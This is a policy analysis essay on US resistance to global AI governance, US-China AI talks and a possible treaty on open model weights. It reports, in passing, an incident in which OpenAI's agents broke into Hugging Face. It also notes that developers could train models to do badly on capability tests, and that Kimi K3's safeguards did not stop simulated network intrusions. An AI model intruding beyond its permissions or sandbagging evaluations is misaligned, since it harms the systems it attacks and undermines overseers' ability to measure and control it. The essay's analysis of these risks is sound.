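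Guterres could draw on a brief from the scientific Panel, dated the day before, about AI agents and the risk of losing human control. The brief cited an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face as evidence. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) describes it as warning of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. Within eight months of the Panel's appointment, its work was lending weight to a call for more oversight, although the Panel had issued no orders. The Americans might have had this sort of influence in mind in February.

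Trump said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and announced that his government would from now on call AI "super intelligence". He said the people who warn about AI are the same people who warn about climate change. The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026) reports that he again called AI safety warnings a hoax. He also said America was well ahead of China and everyone else, and that he would not stifle the growth of something bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

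Kratsios and Helberg had objected mainly to who would make the rules, and negotiators could meet that objection by leaving enforcement to each government. Trump was objecting to the reason for having rules. The difference matters for a treaty on weights because if a president believes that the danger is invented, he will see no reason to sign one, however carefully negotiators draft it.

But he didn't hold to that position for the whole speech. He said that American law enforcement would rein in the industry if necessary, and Xinhua reports that he named the Department of Justice as the agency that would watch AI closely. This suggests he accepted that AI could do harm. He seems to have objected partly to the warnings and partly to the idea that foreigners should act on them.

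Others at the UN that week disagreed with him, including the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, who were going to the Security Council to ask for oversight. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, also noted that Trump was due to meet the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in New York within days. The two governments agreed that month to hold talks on AI, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, so the US does not object to every international discussion of AI.

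### Autonomous weapons and the Manchester Compact

In almost all of these cases, nobody had asked the United States to accept a legal duty. The talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, are an exception, because many governments wanted them to end in a treaty. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that the conference did not decide whether the text will be binding.

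The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, so it was willing to use the forum and work on a text, but it did not want the text to create an obligation. This is better evidence about American attitudes to binding rules than anything that happened in Paris or New Delhi, because a binding rule was a real option. It is also consistent with Paris, where the United States did not sign the separate statement on military AI.

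It is less clear how far this applies to model weights. A treaty on autonomous weapons would limit what the American armed forces may use in a war, and large military powers tend to resist such limits whatever the technology, as Russia also did. A treaty on weights would mainly restrict what companies may publish, and the armed forces could keep using closed models much as before. The proposal in Geneva was also a negotiating position, which the United States may abandon or harden over the next two years.

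*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on the day of Trump's speech that Prime Minister Andy Burnham planned to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a global agreement on AI, presenting the country as an honest broker. On 30 November Burnham named the plan the Manchester Compact. It would call for people to be able to intervene in what AI systems do, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

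The G20 has no founding treaty and its leaders normally issue declarations, so the Compact would most likely be a political commitment. The United States has not yet had to sign or refuse it. The closest it has come to answering was in Chapel Hill, three months before Burnham named the plan, when it asked G20 members not to create AI oversight bodies or new rules.

American objections would depend largely on who carried out the independent checks. If the Compact gave that job to a new international organisation, that organisation would be exactly what the White House had asked the G20 not to build. If each country used its own institutions, the Americans would have one less reason to object, though they might still dislike the idea of new rules. Because the G20 works by consensus, they could also insist on weaker wording before agreeing.

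The United States most strongly opposed a scientific panel that had no powers, but it signed a declaration that was also non-binding. Legal force therefore does not predict how it responded to a text or body. It seems to object to standing bodies, particularly at the UN, more than to one-off texts.

| Forum | Legal force | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly, August 2025: creation of the Panel and the Global Dialogue | Not binding on states | Let the resolution pass without a vote |
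| UN General Assembly, February 2026: appointment of the Panel's members | Binds no state; the Panel only reports on research | Asked for a vote and voted against |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026: declaration | Political commitment | Rejected "global governance" in a speech, then signed |
| Global Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026 | None; the co-chairs write a summary | Had already called the forum an overreach |
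| G20 under the US presidency, September 2026 | No text or body proposed there | Asked members not to create new AI rules or oversight bodies |
| UN arms conference, November 2026: rules on autonomous weapons | Undecided | Took part and proposed a path to a non-binding agreement |
| G20 under the British presidency, 2027: Manchester Compact | Probably a political commitment | Has not yet had to sign or refuse |

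## The American case against global AI governance, premise by premise

American officials have made their case against global AI governance mostly in speeches and answers to reporters, and they have seldom spelled out how one step leads to the next. They have argued that limits would help China catch up, that international rules slow innovation, that the wrong people would write those rules, and that rules ought to be local. A related worry, familiar from arms control, is that other countries would cheat. The numbered premises below are reconstructions, and the speakers left some of them unsaid.

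A reason to stay out of a UN body is not necessarily a reason to refuse a treaty. Even an objection to treaties that slow AI down may not apply to one that only stops companies from publishing certain weights.

### The lead over China

President Trump made this argument several times in September 2026. On 13 September he told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins" and blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warnings about the technology (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He received the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at the White House on 24 September. Two days later he said that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" (Al Jazeera, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). He came closest to stating a principle in a remark reported by Reuters: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump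 says he does not want to 'integrate' with China on AI*, 2026).

Trump also said that "they" wanted to stop American progress because the country was so far ahead. Reuters places the remark right after his account of the talks with Xi, so "they" seems to mean the Chinese. In Al Jazeera's longer quotation, it follows a complaint about people who predict disaster, so he may have meant his critics at home. On 29 September he said more clearly that governing AI with Xi would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese rivals, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

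The argument needs four premises:

1. The United States is ahead of China in AI.
2. A limit costs the country in front more than the country behind, because the leader reaches the limit first and must wait there while the other catches up.
3. A limit that costs the United States more than China helps China win a race that matters enormously.
4. The United States should not accept a limit that does this.

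Premise 2 is quite plausible if the proposal is to slow the development of AI, which is what Trump and his allies had in mind. Trump spoke of brakes, and House Speaker Mike Johnson was arguing against a moratorium when he told Fox Business that the country would "lose the race to China".

Unlike a limit on training, a limit on publishing weights would let American companies keep training models as fast as they liked and selling access to them. The first companies to reach the limit would be Chinese, because they have the most capable open-weight models.

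### How large the lead is

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of ability. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The American government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has reported similar gaps. After tests in April, CAISI (2026) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open-weight model, released in June, was about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from the previous December. In hacking, it matched an American model from February, only four months older.

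Then in July the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3. Policymakers in Washington had taken comfort in a US lead of six to 12 months, but Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that this lead might have collapsed. Counterpoint Research (2026), an analyst firm, placed K3 just behind the two best closed models on a widely used index.

K3 did less well in a government test of its hacking. CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave K3 and several American models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The best American models took over the program, the most serious outcome, in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while K3 never did (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The set of tests was small, but the difference is too large for that to explain it.

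K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, narrowed the gap in some areas but not in others. When it was released in late October, it ranked fourth on the general index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). It scored 67 percent on a test of command-line coding, up from K3's 13 percent. On a scientific version of that kind of test, it scored 38 percent by Moonshot's own figures, compared with 63 and 68 percent for the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models. By early December it trailed the top closed models by 11 or 12 points on the general index (EconoTimes, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*), a wide gap for a model that scores 55 (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

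Some of the disagreement comes from the tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. The likely reason is that developers can prepare a model for a test they have seen. CAISI found a similar discrepancy with GLM-5.2. The model's developer, Z.ai, placed its coding between two recent versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, but on a test that CAISI wrote, the model did significantly worse than a version of Opus older than both.

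Trump is right that the United States leads, probably by four to ten months. The lead could be larger if American companies are holding back better models than the ones outsiders have tested. Whether this is "a lot" depends on what the lead is for. It is long enough to win customers, but not very long for a country that has to repair the software in its hospitals and power stations before everyone can download a capable hacking tool.

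The United States has no lead in open-weight models. Counterpoint found no Western open model as capable as K3 or GLM-5.2, and Franzen expected K3.1 Pro to take first place among open models once Moonshot published the weights.

### When the lead argument favours a limit

Read literally, Trump's principle that a leader does not "open it up" is an argument against publishing weights, because a company that publishes its best model opens it up to everyone, including every laboratory in China. American companies' open models are currently weaker than the Chinese ones, so publishing them gives away little, but the principle would apply in full to a company that published a frontier model.

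There are three possible outcomes: companies in both countries publish their most dangerous models, only Chinese companies do, or nobody does. The lead argument is a good reason to fear the outcome where only Chinese companies publish, which a purely American limit would produce. But it gives no reason to prefer everyone publishing to nobody publishing. The aim of a reciprocal limit, which both governments could check, is that nobody publishes.

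A narrow lead makes such a limit more attractive to Washington. If Chinese open models trail the American frontier by half a year, American companies' filters provide only half a year of protection, and the United States cannot change that alone. The United States could also lose its lead, and a limit binding both countries would then hold China back, which has some value to a government that believes the winner takes everything.

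How dangerous Chinese models are also matters, because being ahead of China does not protect against a criminal who has downloaded one. The British and American testers gave Kimi K3 a simulated company network to break into, a task of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, but finished the attack in one attempt out of ten. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders, so the result is evidence about the risk to small, badly protected organisations, not to a bank. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions about biology much more often than American models did. An attacker could use either model against targets in either country.

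Moonshot seems to take the risk seriously. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company says it measured the new model's ability to write working attack code and reduced that ability before releasing the weights. The model still scored 64 percent on Artificial Analysis's index of hacking skills, up from 41 percent for K3.

The administration's simplest argument is that the danger is imaginary, and Trump again called the warnings a hoax after the summit. That claim is hard to reconcile with his own government's actions. Its testers published the findings about K3 and GLM-5.2, and on 25 September the White House said it had agreed with China to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

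A better answer is that winning would itself help deal with the risk, and Superville and Tang report that Trump holds this view. Defenders with the best models could find and fix flaws before attackers with weaker ones found them. This is a serious alternative to a treaty, but it requires a lead long enough for people to install the fixes, so it becomes less convincing as the lead shrinks.

China might also refuse. *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?* (Mathis, 2026) cites an Associated Press report that Chinese leaders suspect talk of safety rules is an American attempt to slow them down and create a monopoly. A limit on open weights would do little to ease that suspicion, since it would mainly affect Chinese companies. The limit might favour the United States too much for China to agree to it, which is nearly the reverse of Trump's worry.

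Samm Sacks, a fellow at Johns Hopkins University, told the AP that Trump and Xi did not need a full agreement on rules and only had to acknowledge that AI posed risks to both countries. Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts this position even with that of Xi, who has said that the technology must develop under human control.

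The argument that the United States must keep its lead is therefore a reason to reject a binding obligation to slow down, but not a reason to reject a forum, since a government can attend talks without giving up any advantage. The argument is also compatible with a limit on weight release, provided that China accepts the same limit and the United States can check that China complies.

### Innovation

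Michael Kratsios gave the fullest official version of this argument in his New Delhi speech. A focus on safety and "speculative risks", Kratsios said, inhibits competition, entrenches incumbents and cuts developing countries off from the AI economy. He compared AI to nuclear power, which in his view could have brought abundance but went largely unrealised for decades. His argument runs roughly like this:

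1. People benefit from AI only if companies build it and others adopt it widely.
2. International rules make AI slower and more expensive to build and adopt.
3. The benefits that people lose in this way are worth more than the harm that the rules prevent.
4. So governments should not adopt international rules.

Kratsios cited no study to support premise 2 or premise 3, but he did give figures on the strength of the American industry. Its four largest AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and more than three quarters of the billion people who used the leading American platforms lived outside the United States. The industry has grown very fast without international rules, but these figures don't show how fast it would have grown with them.

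Vance's complaint in Paris about the cost of complying with Europe's privacy law is closer to evidence, but that law covers almost any organisation that handles personal data. A treaty on open weights would apply to a handful of developers, and only to their decision about whether to release a model's weights. Even if a study found that European regulation was very costly, that finding would not help estimate the cost of such a treaty.

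The right evidence would cover people who need the weights of the most capable models and could not make do with an older open model or a closed service. Most customers would probably lose little without open weights. Moonshot AI sold access to K3.1 Pro from the day it announced the model and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November, so customers could use the model well before anyone could download it. They also paid half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 from the start, and Moonshot could have charged that price without ever publishing the weights. Over time, though, open weights let other companies run the same model and compete on price, which a closed service does not allow. Hospitals, researchers and others who need to run or alter a model themselves would lose more.

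Kratsios's own account of adoption also weakens his argument. He named a lack of public trust and uncertainty about regulation as the two main things holding back AI in the United States. A major attack carried out with a published model would probably damage trust far more than a release limit would. His comparison with nuclear power has the same problem. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did a lot to turn the public against nuclear power, so part of the lesson is that safety failures can set an industry back decades.

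Defenders of the administration could still reply that a release limit is the wrong kind of rule. Kratsios favours regulation by sector and by use, while a release limit applies to a model regardless of its intended use. The point about incumbents, which Vance also made in Paris, applies too, since sellers of closed models would no longer have to compete with free ones at the top of the market. A high threshold would reduce this problem but not remove it, because few companies can train a model like K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion weights, but many more can build on it.

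The innovation argument is strongest against broad regulation of how companies develop and use AI. It has some force against a limit on a few very capable models, though less than the officials who make it tend to assume. It has almost no force against a forum, unless Kratsios is right that the "atmosphere of fear" at such meetings discourages people from adopting AI.

### Capture by adversaries or bureaucracies

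The administration worries about who would end up in control of international rules. Its AI Action Plan includes an item headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", as CSIS notes. Kratsios worries as much about officials, and repeated in New Delhi his warning that centralised control could lead to tyranny. Put together, the argument is:

1. The governments and officials who take part in an international body shape its rules.
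2. China, or the body's own staff, would have enough influence to obtain rules that serve their interests.
3. Such rules would harm the United States.
4. So the United States should keep these bodies from gaining power over AI.

Some evidence supports premise 2. China published its own plan for global AI governance three days after the American one, with the United Nations as the main forum. At the Security Council that September, its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers", which CSIS reads as a reference to American export controls. He wanted governments to agree on norms and standards by international consensus, and China has cultivated the developing countries that would make up much of that consensus. A UN forum could plausibly call for an end to those controls one day.

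China has also invested heavily in the bodies that set technical standards. But CSIS describes the results as mixed, so such investment does not always lead to influence.

Premises 1 and 2 could just as well support joining these bodies to outvote or outargue China. CSIS warns that by staying away, the United States leaves a vacuum that China appears ready to fill. The administration could reply that its absence makes the bodies matter less, and CSIS partly agrees, since it expects the American refusal to reduce the near-term relevance of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI. Both effects are possible, because a body without the United States could do little about what American laboratories build but could still write standards that foreign customers expect American exporters to meet.

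An ordinary treaty is less exposed to capture than a standing body, because governments can read the text before they sign it. The risk comes from decisions left for later, and a limit on open weights would involve at least one, since somebody would have to update the capability threshold as models improved. If a majority of members could change the threshold, China and its partners might set it where it hurt American companies. If every member had a veto, China could block any change it disliked, and the threshold would soon be out of date.

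Negotiators could write the tests into the treaty itself, or let the threshold expire unless all the members renewed it. Neither solution is perfect, but any agreement about a fast-moving technology has this drafting problem. The capture argument applies mainly to forums with open-ended powers, and much less to an obligation with fixed terms.

### Sovereignty and speech

Kratsios's claim that AI governance must be "local" rests on more than dislike of the United Nations. He told governments in New Delhi that real AI sovereignty meant owning and using the best technology for their own people and "charting your national destiny". American systems, he said, would come without "embedded political orthodoxies". He also listed the prevention of censorship among the aims of the law that the administration wanted from Congress. Vance had made the point about censorship more forcefully in Paris. The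 argument has two strands, which share a conclusion:

1. Countries differ in what they need from AI and in what they think people should be free to say with it.
2. Global rules would override these differences.
3. Governments that censor their own citizens would help write the rules, and could use them to restrict speech elsewhere.
4. So each country should make its own rules.

This argument is persuasive for many questions about AI. Countries reasonably disagree about whether a school may use a chatbot to grade essays, or how a model should discuss religion, and they have little need to agree. Rules against "disinformation" or "harmful content" would endanger free speech if authoritarian governments helped define those terms.

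Published weights are a harder case for localism because people in other countries can download them. When CAISI wanted to test GLM-5.2, it downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on rented cloud servers, without needing anything from Z.ai or the Chinese government. Anyone else in the United States could have done the same. American law can regulate what American companies publish, but if a Chinese company publishes a model that helps people make a biological weapon, Americans face the risk however good their own rules are. A country that wants to decide for itself which dangers to accept needs some influence over what is published abroad, and a treaty is the usual way to get it.

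A treaty that a country joins freely is also a poor example of lost sovereignty, since governments make such promises expecting something in return.

The best reply is that a limit on open weights would hurt other countries more than the United States. A government that downloads a model can run it on its own machines, and no foreign company or ministry can later switch it off. A limit would remove that option for the most capable models and leave smaller countries dependent on American or Chinese services. They would have good reason to call this a loss of sovereignty, and many of them would be voting on the treaty. The United States has its own frontier companies and would lose little beyond part of its argument for why foreign buyers should choose American AI.

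A treaty could list the AI abilities it covers, such as help with biological weapons or with attacks on computer networks, and forbid members from adding political content to the list. That would answer most of Vance's complaints about speech. It would not settle whether American courts would treat publishing weights as speech under the US Constitution.

This argument is strongest against broad regulation, particularly of what AI systems may say. It also counts against any supranational body that could overrule a member country. A short treaty on a few dangerous AI abilities would avoid most of the objection.

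### Cheating

The compliance argument does not appear in Kratsios's New Delhi speech or in the reports of Trump's remarks after the summit with Xi. It is an old one in arms control, and its best-known American expression is Ronald Reagan's "trust, but verify", which he liked to repeat about nuclear treaties with the Soviet Union. Someone who thinks verification is impossible for AI would argue as follows:

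1. Each country would gain by breaking a limit on AI while the others kept it.
2. Nobody could tell that it had done so.
3. The United States would keep its word, so it would end up worse off than with no limit at all.
4. So it should refuse.

This argument is strong when applied to a cap on training. A company can train a model in a building that looks like any other data centre and tell no one. A government that secretly went over the cap would also gain, since it could use the better model itself.

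Publishing is different because it is public. Moonshot AI announced the release date of K3.1 Pro's weights in advance, and its Hugging Face page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, now offers them to anyone, with instructions. A company that hid such a page from foreign governments would also hide it from nearly all its users, so it would gain very little from publishing. Premise 2 is therefore mostly false for a limit on release, and premise 1 is doubtful because publishing in secret has little point.

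Cheating would take other forms. Someone could leak the weights anonymously while the government denied all knowledge. A company could give them privately to favoured customers and say it had published nothing. Most disputes would probably be over whether a published model was above the threshold. Developers now have a reason to exaggerate what their models can do, as Z.ai seems to have done with coding, but under a treaty they would have a reason to understate it. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the relevant tests, knowing that users could later restore the ability with a little fine-tuning.

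Other governments could at least download the model and check for themselves. CAISI did this with GLM-5.2 and found it weaker than advertised. Under a treaty, it would be looking for models that were stronger than advertised.

A government can correct a breach of a missile limit by destroying the missiles, but nobody can recall published weights. Detecting a breach after publication can still deter a government that cares about the penalties or its reputation. But it cannot undo a release dangerous enough to matter on its own, so a treaty would need a way to test models before their weights are published.

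There is a small precedent for testing a model before its weights are released. Moonshot launched K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American testers released their assessment on 23 July. They could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted, and they had no power to stop the release. But they examined a Chinese model's hacking skills before its weights were due, without a treaty and without entering a Chinese laboratory. If a treaty required a longer interval between a model's launch as a service and the release of its weights, they could test much more thoroughly.

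## The AI agreements Washington does accept

In 2026, American officials attacked UN panels and oversight bodies but made agreements about AI elsewhere. President Trump discussed AI with Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and the two governments agreed on a dialogue and a channel for warning each other about incidents. The United States also organised friendly countries around American chips and models. None of these arrangements is a treaty, but they are a better guide to what this administration will agree to than its speeches at the UN.

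### The talks with China, from May to September

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first American president to do so in nine years. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit reports that the two countries agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models, and that he didn't think China would be doing so if it were ahead. He expected to put American best practices and values into the guardrails and then "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

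Trump and Bessent both assume that the United States leads in AI. Trump said in September that a country in the lead doesn't open AI up to its rival, but Bessent thought the lead made talks possible. If Bessent is right, Washington would do well to negotiate before the lead shrinks.

The May summit produced at most a plan to talk about AI, since China's commerce ministry later counted the September talks as the first AI dialogue. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, for which Stanford's DigiChina project consulted specialists, examined the "uncertain promise" of the newly announced channels for dialogue. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was more hopeful and thought the meeting had helped move AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks.

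On 20 September, after meeting Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reports that he wanted more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers". The Chinese state news agency mentioned only issues "relating to AI".

Bessent later told CNBC that the dangers he had in mind were AI agents that run out of control and non-state actors, including hackers. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that he also discussed the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He blamed OpenAI's management rather than "a group of agents", and said the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked. That remark is odd given the administration's insistence to others that it must not slow down, but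 it fits a view in which companies answer for their own mistakes and governments only warn each other about the consequences.

According to China's commerce ministry, as reported in CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, He and Bessent lead the AI dialogue for their countries and held it within the existing trade consultations, a detail American officials did not stress. This arrangement has the advantage that trade talks are already held regularly and involve people close to both presidents. But it also puts AI safety in the same negotiations as tariffs and chip sales. Looser American chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week, and negotiators could be tempted to trade concessions on AI safety for concessions on chips, or the reverse.

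### The September agreement

The White House published the outcome of the Washington summit late on 25 September. The United States and China had established the Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and would hold the next exchange by November. They had also agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China's State Council released its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two versions side by side. They match almost word for word, except that China's version uses the name AI Dialogue.

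The White House announced that both leaders had decided to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese government kept using "artificial intelligence". This is a small sign that the two governments may have agreed on less than it appeared. They will probably find it harder to agree on what counts as a dangerous model than on what to call the technology.

The agreement commits the two governments to little. Exchanging views requires neither to change anything, and agreeing to a channel requires them at most to set one up. The two summaries contain no terms on ratification, duration or breach, which governments usually include when they mean to bind themselves. The agreement is best read as a political commitment, although the United States did accept a forum with its main rival.

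Kratsios quickly set limits on the new forum, posting that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump had written on the morning of the summit that both he and China wanted to leave AI as it was. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, concluded that the administration's public posture and its private diplomacy did not fully match. That seems right, though the gap is smaller than it looks, because an exchange of warnings leaves AI almost exactly as it is.

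### What would set off an alert?

Nobody has publicly defined what counts as an incident. The day after the White House announcement, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. By 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the governments still had not said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report, or what either side should do after an alert.

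The Hugging Face attack shows why these gaps matter. American AI agents attacked an American company, so Washington may not have had to tell Beijing anything. If the agents had broken into a Chinese hospital's network instead, the United States would presumably have sent a warning, but it is unclear whether it would have had to name the model, hand over the logs or make OpenAI shut the agents down. It is also unclear whether China, if it noticed the intrusion first, should wait for an explanation before treating it as an attack. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, worries about this kind of misreading. He cites the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War as an example of what such communication can do, but argues that the United States and China lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond.

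So far, the channel is less clearly specified than the Cold War hotline to which reporters have compared it. When the United States and the Soviet Union created the hotline in June 1963, they signed a memorandum whose annex specified the telegraph circuits, the route of the cable and the equipment at each end. An AI alert also needs more definition than a hotline does, because a leader who fears a nuclear war knows when to use the hotline, but an official who learns that a model has behaved strangely in a test does not know whether to send an alert.

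Chinese commentators have asked for much more. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, set out an agenda for the November talks. It proposed that the two countries first agree on how to classify and grade risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen to a government that failed to report. Such consequences would make reporting much closer to an obligation than a courtesy. The account also wanted more countries to have a voice, which Washington would surely resist.

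The account, which isn't a negotiating position, was purportedly based on conversations with people involved on the Chinese side of the talks, who said that time had been short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific questions in November.

### Did the November round happen?

On 10 November Bessent described what the United States wanted from the next stage. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that as the technology advanced, so would "the need to engage in new areas of risk management".

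Of everything senior administration officials have said about the talks, Bessent's remark about testing before release is the most relevant to a treaty on model weights. A limit on weights would also have to apply before release, whereas notification deals with harm that has already started. But Bessent spoke only of comparing testing methods, not of requiring tests, and he did not distinguish between closed and open-weight models. China's public summary of the September agreement did not mention testing.

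Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Their governments gave rather different accounts of their discussion of AI. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's safety risks and wanted AI to stay under human control. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", then admitted that they "didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that on the same day he said he opposed strong regulation meant to control or suppress the technology and would not allow it.

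Bessent reported a more specific result on 20 November, when he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions no such agreement, so for now the only source for it is the American account.

Even that version is inconsistently worded. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first speaks of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions", and finally of launching a "major military operation". The first wording would rule out a drone that picks its own targets, while the last would allow thousands of them as long as a person had ordered the operation. The narrower reading is more likely, because the United States was in Geneva that same week arguing for a non-binding agreement on autonomous weapons.

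It is unclear whether the formal round of the Dialogue took place. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not announced a date for the round. None of the summit reports cited above mentions a separate session, and a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still describes the next dialogue as planned for that month. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen to discuss AI risks, and in November that the summit would advance the Dialogue. The two governments may therefore have treated the leaders' conversation as the exchange they had promised.

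The known results from November are an undefined phrase about minimum guardrails and an understanding on military AI that only one side has described. Neither side published alert thresholds or testing standards. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The American coalition and its Chinese rival

The agreements the United States has made with its partners are mostly about supplying AI. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea and Israel were among the first to sign its declaration, and India joined during the New Delhi summit in February 2026. A second text, the Declaration on AI Opportunity, followed in June 2026. Its title recalls Vance's opening line in Paris. A declaration is normally a political commitment, and nothing about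 Pax Silica suggests that Washington wanted it to be legally binding.

The American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025, has more practical force. Groups of companies send the Commerce Department proposals for complete packages, including chips, data centres, models, security measures and applications, and name the countries they want to sell to. If the government approves a package, it can support the sale with loans, guarantees, political risk insurance and diplomatic help. The companies must still follow American export controls.

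A foreign buyer in this programme signs contracts rather than a treaty. The contracts bind the buyer and the companies, and American law also binds the companies, but the United States government takes on no duty to other states. It can rewrite the programme whenever it wants, which is probably much of the appeal for Washington.

China's rival offer is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it launched in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg says China presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council in September that steps taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan was partly complaining about American chip controls, but the same objection would also apply to a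 treaty that kept poorer countries from downloading the best models.

Open-weight models are central to the Chinese pitch, and some good evidence supports it. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that when his team tried to defend itself with closed American models, their safeguards blocked the work, so the team used an open Chinese model instead. One case can't show whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall, but this one makes it harder for Washington to persuade other governments that closed American services are the safe choice.

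American officials responded to China's organisation in August 2026 by drafting a letter that would tell other countries to choose between the American coalition and China's framework. That choice would be awkward for countries that buy American chips and use Chinese models. The draft shows what some officials wanted, not what their government decided, but it marks a change from the usual American complaint. The United States had objected at the UN to global bodies as such, while the officials who drafted the letter objected to countries joining China's framework.

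A coalition that requires countries to pick a side could not easily write a treaty on open weights, because the companies with the best open-weight models are in China. Even if its members agreed to stop publishing weights, their citizens would go on downloading Chinese models such as Kimi. The coalition could still help coordinate tests or settle a common position before talks with Beijing, but the requirement to pick a side could make those talks less likely.

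### A pattern with exceptions

The administration prefers agreements with a few parties that it chooses itself. It has accepted forums for discussion, but not bodies with their own staff and mandate, and it has avoided legal duties to other countries. The Super Intelligence Dialogue, Pax Silica and the Exports Program all fit this description, although they have little else in common.

The New Delhi declaration fits this pattern less well, because it had a great many signatories and the United States did not choose them. But it created no body and no obligation, so the number of parties seems to matter less than what they set up. Small groups may just be the easiest way to avoid a permanent institution.

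The understanding on military AI is a harder case, because it concerns what the United States itself may do. If Bessent described it correctly, Trump accepted a limit on the American armed forces in return for the same limit on China's. Bessent said that competition between the two countries had nothing to do with it. A treaty on open weights would need the same reasoning, that two rivals can both give up one dangerous practice while they continue to compete. Joe Biden and Xi set a precedent in 2024 when they agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

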